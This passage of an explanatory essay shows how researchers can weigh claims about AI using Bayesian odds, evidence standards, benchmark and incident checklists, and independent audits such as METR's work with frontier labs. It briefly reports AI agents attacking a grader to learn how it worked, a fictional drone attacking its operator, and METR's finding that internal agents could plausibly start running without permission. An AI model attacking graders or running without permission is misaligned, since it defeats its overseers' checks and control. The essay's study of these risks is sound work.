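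The comparison also depends on how loosely one describes the claims. The drone in the story attacked to remove a person who was withholding permission, while METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked to learn how a grader worked. Both fit the description "an AI attacks something it should not", but a description that vague will eventually fit some real event. People are also more likely to remember false claims that later events resembled, so a few striking examples don't show that false claims about AI usually come true.

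Corrections affect the trend when they change how people measure it. Epoch AI's repairs to FrontierMath raised every model's score, so AI was better at mathematics than the old results had suggested. The best models' time horizons also grew faster on METR's revised set of tasks than on the old one. Deleting Weil's post did not change any measurement of what AI could do.

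## What should a researcher require before updating on a claim?

A researcher has to decide how far to believe a new claim before anyone has had time to correct it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can help them decide. It also shows why an outside test should change people's minds far more than a burst of news coverage.

### How much an announcement should count

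The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

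The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company announces that its AI agent can do a task that earlier agents failed. Before the announcement, a researcher gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The researcher thinks a company is three times as likely to make such an announcement if the claim is true as if it is false. Later, an outside team reruns the test successfully. A true claim would pass this rerun 90% of the time and a false one 5%, so the likelihood ratio is 18.

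| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The company's announcement | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Ten articles repeating it | About 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| A successful outside rerun | 18 | 13.5 | 93% |

The ten articles add almost no evidence because newspapers would have repeated the announcement whether or not it was true. Even if their fact-checking together justified a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the probability would rise only to 45%. Someone who mistook each article for a new announcement would triple the odds ten more times and end up more than 99.99% sure.

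Passing the rerun is strong evidence because a false claim would probably fail it. If the outside team used the company's own faulty grader, a false claim might pass 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 90/80, or about 1.1, and a success would raise the probability that the claim is true only from 43% to 46%. A failure in the good rerun would have lowered that probability to 7%.

The starting probability matters too. A sceptic who began at 2% would reach only 52% after the announcement and the good rerun, and would need a second, independent rerun to reach 95%. Researchers have to estimate the starting probability from similar claims that someone has checked systematically, not from counts of exposed errors. Otherwise, they have to admit that they are guessing.

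### The minimum evidence for each kind of claim

Different claims fail in different ways, so a researcher should ask for different evidence before treating each kind as established.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Failures it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A study | Data whose source confirms that they exist | Toner-Rodgers's unnamed materials company |
| A benchmark score | The exact model and settings, transcripts, a grader audit and fresh questions | o3's two scores, Sakana's faulty grader, leaked questions |
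| A proof | A formal check, a faithful statement and a literature search | A sign error, code that proves only a corollary, Erdős problems with existing solutions |
| A demonstration | An outside trial with a count of attempts | Google's edited video, Tesla's unpublished failures |
| An incident | Logs, a replay and confirmation by a second party | The imaginary drone attack, Moltbook posts of unknown authorship |

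Confirming the source of a study's data can take as little as one email. A company that doesn't want publicity can tell a journal's editor in confidence that it supplied the data. This confirmation wouldn't show that the analysis is right, but requiring it would have stopped the materials paper if Toner-Rodgers's company wasn't real.

Before updating on a benchmark score, a researcher should have the model's name and settings, to know what the developer tested, and the transcripts, to see how the model got its answers. Someone should also audit the grader by reading a random sample of the answers it accepted and another of those it rejected. If 60 randomly sampled accepted answers are all correct, probably fewer than 5% of all the answers the grader accepted are wrong.

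If a proof passes a formal check and the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, a researcher needs a literature search only when someone also claims that AI was the first to prove it. If nobody has written the proof in Lean, careful reading by several specialists is the next best check.

At a demonstration, outsiders should choose the task on the day, which rules out a rehearsed route. They should also be able to inspect the controls, which makes it harder to hide an operator. They need to count every attempt, including any the company wants to restart.

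After an incident, logs show what the system did and what people had told it to do. Researchers can test explanations by replaying the incident and changing one condition at a time, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it told the model that its target was real. The second party should have its own access to the evidence, because repeating the first party's account adds no more evidence than the ten articles did.

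Researchers will often lack some of this evidence. Missing evidence should lower their confidence only if it is more likely to be missing when the claim is false. Suppose companies publish transcripts for 80% of their true claims and 40% of their false ones. The absence of transcripts then has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or one third, which cancels the effect of the announcement in the example and returns the researcher to 20%. If companies keep transcripts secret for commercial reasons whether or not their claims are true, the ratio is close to 1.

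### Checklists for studies, benchmarks and incidents

Several groups have published standards with requirements like these. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a standard for science that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence. Nineteen researchers from computing, mathematics, social science and biomedicine agreed on its 32 items. Researchers who follow it state which population their claim is about, where and when they got the data, and which cases they left out and why. They also provide their code and a script that reproduces every result.

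An author who invents data can invent answers to most of these questions too. The link to the dataset is probably the hardest item to fake, but authors with confidential data often can't give one. Kapoor and colleagues also expect their checklist to be less useful when someone can verify a result directly, for example by testing a new drug in a laboratory.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use tests of AI agents. The first two parts each cover one condition: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it solved the task. The third part covers reporting. All ten benchmarks they audited had shortcomings in reporting, and the developers of eight did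 not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

Some of the recommended checks take little effort, such as testing an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, such an agent scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passed because some of the requests are deliberately impossible, and for those the grader only checked that nothing had changed. Benchmark builders can also look for odd patterns in early results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

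*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what AI developers publish about their own tests, starting with benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop it. Under the standard, a developer reports the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the number of runs and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human ones. The developer also states what result would have overturned its conclusion and whether it committed to that in advance. This last requirement is especially useful because it stops developers from deciding after the test what counts as a safe score. But STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could fully comply while describing a bad test. *EvalCards* (2025) is a similar proposal for evaluations of AI models in general.

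Standards for incidents are less settled. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need logs of the agent's activity, details of the system and information about its tools. Public incident databases lack all three because they hold only what people have published or volunteered. A database entry is therefore good evidence that someone reported an incident but poor evidence of its cause. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing report forms, including whether they ask how the reporter found the problem and whether they request logs or outputs.

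*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that reporting frameworks consistently include a timeline and the type and severity of harm. Their designers have not yet agreed on how exact the dates must be, how to describe incidents that involve several AI systems, or how much a first report should include about causes. The Hugging Face breach is a reason to ask for little about causes at first, since OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the agents' motive a month after OpenAI took responsibility.

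The best evidence that any of these standards changes practice comes from one benchmark. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web software, while it was still in development. They found that its grader gave credit for attacks that had not worked. Fixing the flaws reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. However, the checklist's creators chose the benchmark and did the work themselves. For REFORMS, Kapoor and colleagues could cite only research showing that older checklists had improved reporting in other fields.

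### When outsiders cannot run the model

Outsiders can check the proofs and programs that an unreleased model produces, and they can write new problems and watch the company run the model on them. To verify broader claims about what the model can do or how it behaves, they need access to the model, and the company decides whether to give it.

Evaluators can often only send the model prompts and read its answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). For high-stakes questions, they may also need training details, source code, logs and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in its own report.

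In early 2026, METR tried a more ambitious arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. The companies could remove their own non-public information from the public report but had no right to approve it.

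METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn from this arrangement without the public finding out, so a damaging result might never have appeared. It also said that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor important, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. Readers can therefore give real weight to what the report contains, but shouldn't assume a problem is absent because the report doesn't mention it.

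METR later got a much closer look at one company, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's about well-specified tasks.

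Readers can't fully check the estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The right to disclose this was valuable because readers know they are relying on METR's judgement and not on evidence they can see. If a reader thinks METR would reach such a conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. In the earlier example, that would raise the probability from 43% to 75%, well short of the 93% after an open rerun.

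METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. An evaluator's agreement with a company is more informative if the evaluator sometimes disagrees. But when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it warned that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

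Evaluators and companies are still arguing over the terms of independent evaluation. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they assess. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) also reports experts' concern that the companies choose their own reviewers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics have attacked the evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good.

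SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

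Before treating an audit as evidence for a claim, a researcher should find out what the auditors saw, whether they could publish without approval, and whether they examined that claim. An audit of a company's safety controls, for example, is no reason to believe its benchmark scores.

### Should researchers wait?

Some people argue that researchers should withhold belief until someone has checked a claim, because early belief rewards hype. Whoever announces first gets attention, citations and investment, and rarely loses them all after a correction. Kapoor and colleagues warn of a "feedback loop of overoptimism", citing evidence that findings that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that do replicate. Waiting also causes little delay when a check is quick, as when three students discredited GPT-4's perfect score within days.

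Others reply that delay is dangerous when AI is improving quickly or a claim involves serious harm. The ChatGPT meta-analysis was retracted after eleven months, and a warning about a new kind of attack would be useless if researchers waited that long to act on it. In its early-2026 pilot, METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. It expected them to get substantially better at this within months. A company that waited for conclusive evidence might not have it until an incident occurred.

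One answer is that belief and precaution can have different thresholds. A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

take the precaution if p > C / H

A precaution is worth taking when p > C/H, where p is the probability that the claim is true, C is the cost of the precaution and H is the harm it would prevent if the claim is true. Suppose a university hears an unconfirmed report that AI agents can break into one of its servers. Taking the server offline until someone checks would cost $10,000, and a break-in would cost $200,000. The threshold is 5%, so the university should take the server offline if it sees more than a 5% chance that the report is true, even if it thinks the report is probably false. If the shutdown would prevent only half of the damage, the threshold is 10%.

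Journals already do something similar with expressions of concern, and AI companies do it with early warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to prompt preparation before the risk becomes high.

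Anyone who exaggerates the harm can use this answer to justify almost any precaution. The threshold falls to 0.5% if the university's adviser, who may be selling security software, puts the cost of a break-in at $2 million. The estimate of harm therefore needs evidence as much as the claim does. Precautions can also do harm. If CNN's sources are right, the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Intercepting a ship could start a conflict, so C was enormous and the military needed strong evidence first.

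Acting on a claim can also make it look established. When the Congressional Research Service described the materials paper to Congress, readers could reasonably assume that someone had checked it. An organisation can reduce this risk by stating how confident it is in the claim, explaining that it is acting because the precaution requires few resources, and setting a date to review the decision.

Separate thresholds therefore settle much of the dispute over warnings. The university can take its server offline without presenting the report as fact or investing in the company behind it. These thresholds help less with claims of benefits, where acting early means adopting the product being promoted. A school that read the ChatGPT meta-analysis in 2025 might have deprived its students of a real benefit by waiting, or wasted their time by adopting ChatGPT everywhere. It could have tried ChatGPT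 in a few randomly chosen classes and later tested students in all the classes without it.
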